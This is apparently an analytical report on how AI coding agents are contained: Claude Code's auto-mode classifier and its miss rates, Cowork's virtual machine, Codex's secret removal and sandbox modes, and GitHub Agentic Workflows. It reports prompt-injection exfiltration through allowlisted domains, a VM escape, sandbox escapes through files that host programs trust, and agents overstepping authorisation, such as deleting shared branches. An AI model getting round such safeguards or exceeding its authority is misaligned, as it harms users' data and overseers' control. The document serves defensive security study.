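Some common tools don't work inside the sandbox, including Docker and most programs that connect directly to a database. Users can exclude such tools by name, but an excluded command then runs with all the user's permissions. The network check also has a gap, because by default the proxy relies on the host name that the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can allow data exfiltration.

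Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Most commands that used to need approval could therefore run within the sandbox's limits. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped, or whether users examined the remaining prompts more carefully. They may have, since the testers refused more dangerous commands when they had seen fewer prompts. But even the testers' early refusal rate was only about 17%, so the safety gain comes mainly from the limits and depends on how the user sets them. A sandbox that lets the agent read the whole home folder and reach a dozen domains would protect much less than one with tight settings, even if both reduced prompts by 84%.

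### How auto mode judges an action

A sandbox can't detect whether the user wanted an action it permits. Anthropic therefore added auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as a research preview. Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August, and Anthropic's November documentation describes it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

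Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process. Claude Code allows file reads and edits inside the project without consulting the classifier, because the user can review edits later through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it considers the action again, reasoning step by step. If it confirms the block, the agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

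The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't affect its decision, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it directly. But it also has less information. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

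Auto mode also ignores the broad rules many users had written to allow Python and other interpreters, because those rules would let the riskiest commands skip the review.

### What the error rates mean over 1,000 actions

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. In one such incident, an agent deleted branches from a shared repository after misreading an instruction. The classifier missed about 17% of the 52 actions and blocked about 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls made by Anthropic employees. The miss rate is less certain than the block rate because it rests on about nine missed actions, and its standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

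Suppose the same two rates apply to an agent that takes 1,000 actions, 990 harmless and 10 overeager. The classifier would block about 4 harmless actions and 8 overeager ones, and let about 2 overeager ones through. These counts depend on the assumed mix of harmless and overeager actions.

| Overeager actions in 1,000 | Overeager actions missed | Overeager actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
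|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 41.5 | 3.8 |

If overeager actions are rare, most blocks are mistakes, and a user who reviews the blocked actions may learn to ignore them. The number of overeager actions that go unblocked grows with the total number of actions. At one overeager action per thousand, a team whose agents take 100,000 actions a month would have about 17 go unblocked. Most might do little damage, but the calculation counts deleting a temporary file the same as deleting a database.

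Anthropic could have chosen a stricter setting by using the quick first decision alone. That decision missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, or about 84 of the 990 harmless actions in the example. The second review removes nearly all of those interruptions but more than doubles the number of overeager actions missed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

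### Newer measurements

The August article reports several later tests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers had seen. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had stopped. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. That result is mostly due to the models, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against them on average even without permission checks.

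Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* reports a much less favourable result. This independent study tested requests in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Its 128 prompts about server administration led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the counts as 115 misses and 27 correct blocks. The miss rate was 70.3% among the unauthorised actions that reached the classifier, which implies that 51 of the 115 misses never reached it. Most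 of these were presumably file edits inside the project.

The study used deliberately ambiguous prompts and tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model. Its 81% is therefore not a general failure rate, and neither is Anthropic's 17% or 11%. Together, the tests suggest that auto mode is good at recognising dangerous commands but much weaker at judging what a vague request covers. Skipping the classifier for edits to project files is also less safe than it looks, because those edits can change what a live service does.

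### Project settings that ran before the user trusted the folder

A permission prompt can't protect users from what the harness does before showing it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of such flaws. Claude Code asks developers whether they trust a new folder when they open it, but the harness read the project's settings file during startup, before asking. Such a file can define a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a certain point, so a developer who opened a stranger's repository only to review it could end up running its code on their machine.

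The design was based on the assumption that loading settings was harmless preparation and that trust mattered only once the agent started work. Anthropic fixed this by not reading project settings until the user accepts the folder. It now advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

The shell sandbox would not have contained these hooks, because they run outside it with the user's full access. Running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine would have limited the damage to whatever was inside. The fix also leaves the trust decision to yet another prompt, which a hurried developer may accept without reading the settings file.

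Trusting a folder shouldn't let its settings weaken the user's protections either. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings could turn unsandboxed retries back on after the user had turned them off, but they no longer can. A project also can't start a session in auto mode or in the mode that skips checks. Its settings can still loosen some parts of the sandbox unless an administrator has made it mandatory.

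### A harmful request from the user

In Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise, the agent sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The model's safeguards failed because they relied on the assumption that the user's text expressed the user's wishes. Approval prompts rely on the same assumption, and here the user answering them would already have been deceived.

Auto mode shares part of this weakness because it uses the user's messages to decide what is authorised. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every tool call tested when the instruction came from the user's own input. Anthropic's August article describes "hard denies", actions that the classifier should refuse even at the user's request, such as sending secrets outside. The rule is sensible, but a model still has to recognise the action as exfiltration.

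Claude Code's sandbox can block reads of the credentials file and control egress, the two limits that would have held, but its default settings don't guarantee either. Commands can read credential files unless someone blocks access to them. When a command needs a new domain in manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for approval, and the user in this case would probably have given it.

The file rule also has to cover the agent's own reading tool, because a restriction in the sandbox settings applies only to shell commands. Claude Code also offers a strict network allowlist that blocks unknown destinations without asking the user. This allowlist covers only sandboxed commands too, so a company would need to turn off unsandboxed retries and restrict the web-fetching tool separately. These limits belong in settings that the company controls, since an attacker who can persuade an employee to paste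 a prompt may also persuade them to change a setting.

After the exercise, researchers shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack, and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a marker string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### When approval is still useful

Approval works better when people use it to direct the agent than when they must check every step. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may notice that it has misunderstood the task even though each command looks reasonable. Supervising this way takes attention and technical knowledge, and Anthropic expects it to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and work in groups.

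Fixed rules and classifiers also can't judge some actions in advance. Whether an agent should change the structure of a live database may depend on a colleague's work that afternoon, which appears in neither the command nor the conversation. A sandbox can't help much either, because wanted and unwanted changes use the same connection and credential. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

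A user can keep such decisions without returning to constant prompts. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that one kind of rule can require approval before a particular command runs, even in auto mode, such as a command that publishes code to the shared repository. Another kind blocks a command in every mode. Telling the agent "don't push" in conversation is less reliable. The classifier applies the instruction while it remains in the conversation, but the message may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation.

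For routine work that is easy to undo, review often works better afterwards, when the developer can see what changed. Asking for approval in advance makes most sense for the few actions that are hard to reverse, if the person asked can judge them. Anthropic did not expect office workers to judge shell commands, so it chose a virtual machine instead for Claude Cowork, its product for general office work.

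## Claude Cowork and the choice of what runs inside the virtual machine

Claude Cowork does office work, such as sorting documents, filling in spreadsheets and drafting reports, in a folder the user selects. It often writes a small program for the job, so it needs a shell as much as Claude Code does. Anthropic gives the example of a one-line command that finds and deletes every temporary file in a folder. An accountant would have to guess which files the command would match, so asking them to approve it would add little protection.

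Anthropic concluded that when users lack the expertise to judge exceptions, the boundary should always be on and allow none. In an online discussion in March 2026, Felix Rieseberg, who works on Cowork at Anthropic, gave two more reasons for using a virtual machine: the agent gets a computer it can set up freely, and other kinds of sandbox did not support equally firm guarantees about what the agent could do. He told Latent Space, a technology podcast, that a typical office computer has no Python and that some employers don't let staff install anything. An employer that controls the virtual machine's files and network has much less reason to worry about Python running there.

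### What the virtual machine contains

The first version of Cowork used the virtualization software built into macOS and Windows. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, filesystem and list of processes. A script that damages system files therefore damages only this Linux installation. The host computer shares the workspace and a folder of Claude's settings with the virtual machine.

The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's encrypted password store. The virtual machine receives a separate token for each session, with narrower permissions, and Anthropic can revoke that token without revoking the user's credentials. A hijacked agent could still damage or leak anything in the workspace and use any outside service the user had connected.

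Of the six main isolation mechanisms Anthropic describes, two operate outside the virtual machine's Linux kernel and would still work if the agent gained full administrator rights inside the machine. The other four depend on that kernel. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports one consequence of relying on that kernel, a flaw disclosed in July 2026. On Macs, the host shared its whole filesystem with the virtual machine and relied on the kernel inside to restrict access, so a kernel bug could expose the user's SSH keys and cloud credentials.

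The hypervisor had worked as intended, but Anthropic had shared too much through it. Sharing only the chosen folder would have let the host enforce the limit. Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix, according to The Next Web, although the version it released afterwards ran sessions in the cloud by default.

### Moving the agent loop out of the machine

In Cowork's first design, the agent loop, the core of the harness, ran inside the virtual machine as an ordinary Linux user, while the model ran on Anthropic's servers. The hypervisor's limits therefore applied to the agent's file tools as well as its scripts. Claude Code's harness can let a command run outside its sandbox, but Cowork had no process that could grant such an exception.

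The drawback was that if the virtual machine failed to start, nothing in Cowork worked. One person replying to Felix Rieseberg had tried it on a Mac that was itself a virtual machine, got an obscure error and never managed to use the product. Another, from a small regulated company, said the app could fail silently or run forever when it couldn't set up the workspace. The agent couldn't help diagnose the problem because it depended on the same virtual machine.

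Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop to the host and kept running generated code in the virtual machine. Its *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* says that file and web tools now keep working if the virtual machine fails, while shell commands return an error. Organisations that had joined during the research preview were still waiting for the new design in June 2026.

| Component | First design | Later design | Main limit in the later design |
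|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and generated code | Virtual machine | Virtual machine | The hypervisor and the machine's network filter |
| Built-in file tools | Virtual machine | Host | Folder permissions checked by the desktop app |
| Web-fetching tool | Virtual machine | Host | Network settings checked by the desktop app |
| Agent loop | Virtual machine | Host | The ordinary limits on a desktop app |
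| Local MCP servers | Virtual machine, if they could run there | Host | Administrators' choice of which servers to allow |

Anthropic says the move had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still controls which files and network resources are available to code the agent executes. This is true of generated code, and the move may even have improved protection against it, because a hostile script can no longer tamper with a harness running in the same virtual machine. Ubl and Arora prefer separate sandboxes to a shared one for this reason.

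The claim is weaker for the built-in tools. The same agent directs them, and a permission check in the desktop app, instead of the hypervisor, now has to block an injected instruction to read a private file. Anthropic wrote that check, and the components it builds itself have proved less dependable than established hypervisors. A flaw in the loop's code could also expose the user's account, whereas the first design would have confined the damage to the virtual machine and its shared folders.

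Exceptions have also returned, at least in Claude for Government, the version for public agencies. According to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, its file tools ask the user before reading or writing outside the attached folders. An office worker can judge a request to open a named folder more easily than a shell command, but may still approve it without reading it. "Minimal" is therefore fair for generated code but too generous for Cowork as a whole. The change was still reasonable, since some customers couldn't start the old version.

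### Local MCP servers on the host

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host. They were harder to audit inside the virtual machine, and updates to it could break the software they relied on. Some servers had to work with programs on the user's computer, such as a database, and could only run on the host, so they lost no isolation in the move. However, a server that only converts documents could have stayed inside the virtual machine, and moving it removed the boundary between it and the host.

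Anthropic now treats local MCP servers like any other software users install, and lets administrators decide which to allow. However, unlike a spreadsheet program, which mostly does what its user tells it to do, an MCP server takes requests from an agent that may have just read a stranger's text. Even a well-written server can therefore become a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its access. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from a company that helps businesses secure the product, warns that local servers may have excessive access to the machine. It also quotes Anthropic as saying that it "doesn't security-audit or manage any MCP server".

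The security risk depends heavily on which servers a company allows. In Claude for Government, Anthropic disables local servers that come with plugins, and users can't add their own connectors, which link Claude to outside services. Elsewhere, companies can turn off local servers through their device-management software. A network allowlist can't replace these controls because, in the government version, it covers shell commands and page fetches but not connectors, which contact their services directly from the user's device.

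Computer use, which lets the agent click and type on the user's real screen, also runs outside the virtual machine. Anthropic warns that it lacks the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools.

### Shared folders and misleading links

Cowork offers three mount modes, which determine what the agent may do with a shared folder.

| Mode | What the agent may do | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
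| Read-only | Read files | Contracts or reference material that must stay unchanged |
| Read-write | Read, create, change and delete files | A working folder with a recent backup |
| Read-write without delete | Read, create and change files, but not delete them | Drafts and records that should not disappear |

In the last mode, an agent that can change a file may still be able to replace everything in it, so the user needs a backup or an earlier version.

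The hypervisor can't protect a document that the user has chosen to share, but administrators can limit which folders users may attach. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* described such a limit for companies that run Claude through another provider, but the agent could read and write everything inside an attached folder. By November, Anthropic had added a read-only setting for individual folders. It advises against allowing the whole home folder, because that folder holds SSH keys and Claude can read allowed folders even when they are set to read-only. Harmonic Security reports that users of the standard product have been able to attach their home folder or a whole drive since September, although Cowork keeps SSH keys and some cloud credentials off limits.

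A symbolic link, which is a file name that leads to another location, can defeat a folder check that looks only at the written path. For example, if the workspace contains a link called "notes" to a private folder elsewhere on the disk, the check finds "notes" inside the workspace and allows access, and the operating system then follows the link to the private folder. Anthropic therefore says that software must resolve links before it validates a path, so that the check applies to the real destination. This also catches paths that use ".." to move up into a parent folder. The program must then open the same location it checked, since someone could change the link in between.

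### Data sent through an approved domain

Cowork's network filter had a similar weakness, because it checked the name of a destination but not who would receive the data. Code in the virtual machine could reach only a short list of domains, including api.anthropic.com, because Cowork has to call Anthropic's own service to work.

In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that hidden instructions in a document could make the agent send a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the transfer because Anthropic's domain was on its allowlist. It didn't check whose account the request used, and the user never had to approve anything. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test, Opus 4.5, which resists injection better, also sent out customer records.

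PromptArmor, a company that monitors the security of AI products, says that the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in Anthropic's chat product, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it when Cowork appeared. If so, a known flaw reached users who were less able to spot an attack. Anthropic had advised those users to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor quotes the developer Simon Willison's objection that this is unfair to people who don't program. Anthropic still gives the same advice in its safety guidance.

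Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic's service. The proxy accepts only requests carrying the token issued to the current session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. That is a good reason not to rely on the servers, but a filter on the host could also identify which virtual machine sent each request. The filter would be safer on the host, because code with administrator rights inside the virtual machine might be able to alter the proxy. The flaw disclosed in July involved code gaining those rights. Anthropic's newer cloud sessions send all outbound traffic through a proxy outside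 the sandbox, where code inside the sandbox cannot reconfigure it.

Anthropic now suggests thinking of an allowlist as "a capability grant", since allowing a domain allows every function reachable there. When administrators add a domain, they need to check whether it accepts uploads and who could read them. They should also remove domains the sandbox no longer needs. Moving the agent loop to the host removed the most obvious reason for generated code to contact Anthropic's service, but in Claude for Government, shell commands can still reach Claude's service address when the allowlist is empty.

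Anthropic says that when a company collects Cowork's activity logs, the product automatically adds the log collector's hostname to the session's allowlist. This presents little risk if the collector belongs to the company. If many customers share the host, however, the filter cannot distinguish between their accounts when data is sent there.

### Monitoring what happens inside

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors programs, files and connections on employees' computers for signs of an attack. This software can detect Cowork's virtual machine only as a single hypervisor process and cannot inspect what runs inside it. A commenter replying to Felix Rieseberg said that security teams often block virtual machines for this reason, and suggested building one that includes the company's own sensors. These sensors would restore some visibility, but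 they would run in the same virtual machine as the code they monitor.

Anthropic first let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it admitted is not the same as live monitoring. Its *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* now describes a real-time stream of events that companies can send to their own security systems. The events include each tool call, whether it succeeded, and whether the user approved it. By default they leave out prompts and tool inputs, so a security team can see that a shell command ran but not which one. Companies can turn on these details for many sessions, but they then have to protect logs full of private material.

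Large customers can also retrieve transcripts of Cowork sessions. In June, Cowork activity did not appear in Anthropic's audit logs or its Compliance API, a service that gives companies records of their employees' use of Claude. Harmonic Security reports that the Compliance API has covered Cowork sessions for Enterprise customers since 26 August 2026. Anthropic captures the transcripts as requests reach its servers, so they omit anything on the user's device that is never sent to Anthropic.

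The event stream and the transcripts show what a user asked for and which tools the agent chose, but they show less about what generated code did. If a script opens a thousand files and prints only "finished", the transcript may contain only the script and that word. EDR on an ordinary computer could record each file as the script opened it. One advantage of moving the file tools and MCP servers to the host was that EDR should be able to observe them like other programs.

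### Cowork in the cloud

Since July 2026, Cowork has run in the cloud by default, except for Enterprise customers, who have to turn this on. Some existing desktop users can still run it locally. Anthropic said it made the change because users disliked how much disk space and battery power the virtual machine used, and because work stopped when they closed their laptops (Willison, 2026, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*).

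According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the agent loop and generated code now run together again, in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, so a hostile script might interfere with the harness for that session. Connector credentials stay outside the sandbox, so the script would find only session tokens that expire within hours. Anthropic destroys the sandbox when the session ends. When the agent needs a file from the user's computer, the desktop app checks the request and allows access only to connected folders. The sandbox has no direct connection to the user's disk, so a kernel flaw like the one disclosed in July would not expose the disk in the same way.

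The company gives up some control in return. Anthropic's servers process any local files the agent opens, and the company's EDR cannot observe the session. Device-management settings apply only to what the agent reaches through the desktop app. For most individual users, the cloud version is probably safer because it keeps generated code off a computer full of private files. A company that must keep documents on its own machines has good reason to keep using local sessions, provided it limits them to a few folders and reviews the tools that run on the host.

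## OpenAI Codex and the removal of secrets before the agent starts

Cowork's cloud version keeps connector credentials outside the sandbox for the whole session. When OpenAI first ran Codex in the cloud, it let credentials into the sandbox, but only before the agent started. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls this a two-phase model. In the setup phase, scripts install what the project needs, with full access to the internet and the developer's secrets. Codex then removes the secrets, turns off the internet unless the developer has chosen to keep it on, and starts the agent.

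The setup script and the generated code use the same container and files, so the design separates their trust domains in time, by removing secrets before the agent starts. A hijacked agent can then neither copy nor use those secrets, whereas with a credential broker it could still use them. OpenAI relaunched the service in September 2026 and changed how it handles credentials, but the original design is simple enough for any team to copy.

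### A private package and a test run

Suppose a developer asks Codex to fix a failing test in a project that uses a company's private library. Downloading the library requires a token, which the developer has stored as a secret in the Codex settings. The developer has also set an environment variable, a named value that programs can read, to specify the time zone for the tests.

According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex first prepares a container with the right version of the project and runs the setup script, which uses the token to download the library. Codex then removes the token and applies the network setting. Next, the agent reads the failing test, changes the code and runs the tests against the installed library. When it finishes, it presents an answer and a diff listing the lines it changed. The developer can then open a pull request or ask for more work.

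| Item | Setup phase | Agent phase |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Full access | Off by default |
| Download token, stored as a secret | Available to the setup script | Gone from the environment |
| Time zone, stored as an environment variable | Available | Still available |
| Private library | Arrives and installs | Readable and usable |
| Other files that setup writes | Appear on the disk | Still on the disk |
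| Code that runs | The setup script, package managers and packages' own install scripts | The agent's commands, the tests and the installed packages |

If the library's documentation contains a planted instruction to send the token to a stranger, the agent may try to obey, but it will have no token to send and no internet connection. It can still read the library's source code, so if internet access is turned on, a similar instruction could cause it to leak the code.

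Secrets and environment variables are easy to confuse because scripts read both the same way. Environment variables last for the whole task, so a token stored as one remains available to the agent and everything it runs. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who needed working API keys considered storing them as secrets and having the setup script copy them into the environment. The user suspected that this was equivalent to using environment variables from the start, only harder, and was right because the agent gets the keys either way.

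### What setup can leave behind

Removing a secret from the environment doesn't remove copies of it from the disk. In another forum thread, *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a user describes a setup script that puts a GitHub token into Git's global configuration to download private modules. Git keeps that configuration in a plain text file. Unless the script deletes the entry before it ends, the agent can still read the token after Codex removes the secret.

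A team can check whether setup leaves secrets on disk by storing a dummy value as a secret, running setup, and searching the disk for that value during the agent phase. The search would miss a login token that the setup script obtained with the secret and saved, because the token is a different value. The team therefore also needs to know which programs log in during setup.

Caching can spread a leftover credential further. Codex saved the container's state after setup for up to 12 hours so that later tasks could start faster, and on Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment shared that saved copy. A colleague's agent could therefore read a token left there by someone else. Changing the secret or the setup script discarded the saved copy, but only revoking the token would stop someone who had already taken it from using it. A hijacked agent couldn't plant files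 in the saved copy, because Codex made it before any agent started.

Install scripts are a larger gap. Many package managers let a package run its own script during installation, and in the setup phase that script has access to both the secrets and the internet. A malicious package could send the secrets to an attacker before the agent starts. The design is safe only if all code that runs during setup can be trusted with the secrets, yet a project may install hundreds of packages that nobody on the team has read. Anyone who can change the project's list of dependencies can influence what runs during setup.

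The two phases therefore protect secrets from the agent but not from the suppliers of the project's dependencies. Using a token that can only download packages limits the damage, as does pinning each dependency to an exact version. A team could also install the public packages in a separate job that never receives the token.

### Placeholders in the relaunched service

*Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (VeitB, 2026) announced environments that developers prepare once and reuse. CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026) explains that each new task starts from the prepared files. Programs still receive environment variables directly, but for a "network secret" they receive only a placeholder. A proxy substitutes the real value in encrypted web requests to approved destinations.

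This is a credential broker, and it fixes some of the problems with removal. A malicious install script finds only the placeholder, and if setup writes the placeholder to disk, the file contains nothing worth stealing. But a hijacked agent can still misuse the credential, as it could with Vercel's proxy. Removal is better for a token that only setup needs, while a broker suits a service that the tests call throughout the task. A broker that stopped accepting the download token when setup ended would give both kinds of protection.

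Like Vercel's proxy, the placeholder also doesn't cover database passwords, which would still have to enter the environment. Anything left on the disk during setup may also last longer than before, because new tasks start from the same files until someone publishes an updated environment. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that long-lived sandboxes accumulate saved credentials and old code, and recommends rebuilding them on a schedule.

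### Local sandbox modes and the approval policy

On a developer's own computer, Codex has no setup phase after which it could remove secrets, so the developer's SSH keys stay there while it runs. Codex relies instead on a sandbox enforced by the operating system. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes this sandbox as a set of file and network limits that the user controls. It is on by default, unlike Claude Code's sandbox.

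OpenAI's *Sandbox* defines three common modes. In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files in the workspace and run routine commands there, with the network off by default. Danger-full-access mode removes the file and network limits. OpenAI suggests using it inside a container that already provides isolation, and warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in that container, including Codex's credentials.

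The approval policy separately controls when Codex must stop and ask for approval. Under "untrusted", it asks before running any command outside a small trusted set. Under "on-request", it asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, and under "never", it doesn't ask at all. The effect of each policy depends on the sandbox mode.

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Never | Codex can read files, and nobody can grant it more during the run |
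| Workspace-write | On-request | Codex works freely in the workspace and asks before leaving it or using the network |
| Workspace-write | Never | Codex works freely in the workspace, and anything beyond it fails |
| Full access | Never | Codex can do whatever the user can do, without asking |

Inside a tight sandbox, the approval setting "never" is stricter than "on-request", because a tired user has no chance to approve an exception. It becomes dangerous when combined with full access.

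Users can also send approval requests to a second agent, a feature OpenAI calls auto-review. If this reviewer crashes or runs out of time, the action doesn't run. The reviewer sees only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, whereas the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode examines most shell commands. OpenAI therefore depends more on setting the right sandbox limits, since nobody reviews actions within them.

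By default, those limits let Codex read files almost anywhere on the computer, so the network limit is the main protection for SSH keys, as in Claude Code. Users can mark particular files as unreadable. It is safer to do this before turning on the network for commands, because that setting alone gives them unrestricted network access. Limiting commands to chosen domains requires a second setting, which is off by default.

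### The workspace as a channel to trusted programs

A sandbox limits a process while it runs, but the files the process writes remain afterward. Programs outside the sandbox later open those files with the user's full access. For example, a code editor loads the project's settings, Git runs scripts attached to the project, and the developer runs the tests in an ordinary terminal. The workspace is therefore a channel from the agent's trust domain into the user's, and the operating system's file rules don't check whether the contents of those files are safe.

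Even in workspace-write mode, Codex keeps the workspace's .git, .codex and .agents directories read-only, along with everything inside them. This closes some of the most direct routes out of the sandbox. The .git directory can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, so a change there could run code outside the sandbox the next time the developer uses Git. The .codex directory holds Codex's project settings and .agents holds add-ons for agents, so changes to either could affect later sessions.

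NVIDIA would go further and block the agent from changing such files at all, even with the user's approval. This would be awkward for .git, since developers often want the agent to commit its work, which writes to that directory. Having to edit a hook or a settings file by hand is only a small inconvenience.

The protected list has gaps. OpenAI says .agents and .codex are read-only when they exist as directories, so a cautious team could create both in advance. The list also leaves out AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions for Codex, such as how to run the tests. An injected agent could leave instructions there for a later session. The workspace also includes the computer's temporary folder, which many unrelated programs use.

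The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes July 2026 findings that several coding agents, including Codex, got past their limits because trusted programs outside the sandbox acted on what the agents had done inside it. The original research, Pillar Security's *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, concludes that an agent's blast radius includes everything it can write that the host later trusts.

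No list of protected directories can cover all of that, because a coding agent's job is to write programs for people to run. If a developer runs the agent's new test in a normal terminal, the test can read the developer's SSH keys, however strong the agent's sandbox was. Running the test inside the sandbox avoids this. The cloud version has a similar risk because, once the developer merges the agent's diff, the company's build servers may run the changes with credentials that the agent never had. Someone therefore needs to read the diff before it is merged.

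### Tasks that need live services

Keeping the agent offline rules out some useful work. The forum user with private modules found that downloads failed once the agent had started, and had to do them all during setup. That works for dependencies the developer can list in advance, but not when the agent discovers partway through a task that it needs a newer library, or when the tests have to call a payment service. A team can run a local database or a simulated service inside the container, but it has to build the substitute and keep its behavior consistent with the real service.

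OpenAI added optional internet access for the agent phase in June 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said there were "complex tradeoffs" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Codex agent internet access*). According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, developers can write their own allowlist, start from a preset of about 70 domains that programmers commonly need, or allow all domains. They can also restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the web methods that normally fetch information without changing anything.

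The allowlist and the method restriction cover different weaknesses. The preset allowlist includes github.com, where an attacker can open an account and receive uploads, but the method restriction blocks ordinary uploads. A fetch request can still carry stolen data in its URL. This mostly helps an attacker who runs the server and can read its logs, and the allowlist should exclude that server. Either limit would stop the attack in OpenAI's example, where a bug report contains a hidden instruction to send the latest commit to an outside site. The method restriction also breaks some legitimate downloads, because Git uses the blocked POST method when it copies a project over the web.

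The relaunched version can join a company's private network through Tailscale, whose software links computers into such networks. Codex can then test against an internal service without the company exposing that service to the internet. By default, Codex can reach nearly everything on the network, so an injected instruction could make it access those systems too. Tailscale advises labelling the agent's machines and writing access rules for that label. The safest rule would allow access only to a single test service that holds made-up data.

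OpenAI says the managed settings for its own staff exclude full access, allow expected destinations, block others, and require approval for unfamiliar domains. Its defaults differ between products. In the sandboxes that OpenAI hosts for developers who build their own agents, outbound access is on unless the developer restricts it, so a team that moves a job there from Codex has to set the network limit itself.

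## GitHub Agentic Workflows and agents that hold no secrets

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents on build servers, which often hold the credentials that a sandboxed coding agent lacks. It extends GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs automatically at set times or when someone changes the code or opens an issue (a bug report or request). The user describes a task, such as labelling new issues or finding out why a test failed, in ordinary English, and a compiler turns the description into a standard Actions workflow. GitHub (2026) released the product as a public preview in June.

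### Why build systems are a hard setting

According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, a March 2026 account of the design, everything in an Actions workflow shares one trust domain by default. All processes on the runner, the virtual machine that runs the workflow, can see the tokens in its environment variables and configuration files. This suits ordinary automation, because each step does the same thing every time and can use whatever earlier steps installed. It suits an agent less well, because an agent decides what to do as it works and reads issues and web pages written by strangers. The agent may also run overnight, when nobody is there to answer a permission prompt.

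GitHub gives every workflow run a short-lived token. According to the *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, an attacker who stole a token with write permission could change the code or publish a release. The cheat sheet also notes that runs may share cached files, so a file planted during one run could end up in a later release. GitHub has been tightening security for ordinary workflows too. It announced that from 2 December 2026, GitHub Actions would by default block pull_request_target in public repositories, a trigger that lets an outsider's pull request start a workflow with the repository's own privileges.

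For Agentic Workflows, GitHub assumed that an agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels, and misuse the channels it had.

### Which part holds which credential

The design splits the runner into containers. One contains the agent's harness, such as Codex or Copilot, and the code the agent generates. The credentials for the model and the MCP servers are in other containers.

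| Part | Credentials it holds | What it may contact |
|---|---|---|
| Agent container | None that can write to GitHub | The firewall, the API proxy and the MCP gateway |
| Firewall | No service credentials | Internet domains on the workflow's allowlist |
| API proxy | The key for the model service | The model service |
| MCP gateway | The credentials for MCP servers | MCP servers, which it starts in separate containers |
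| GitHub's MCP server | A GitHub token, used only for reading | GitHub |
| Write job, which starts after the agent exits | A GitHub token limited to the permitted kinds of change | GitHub |

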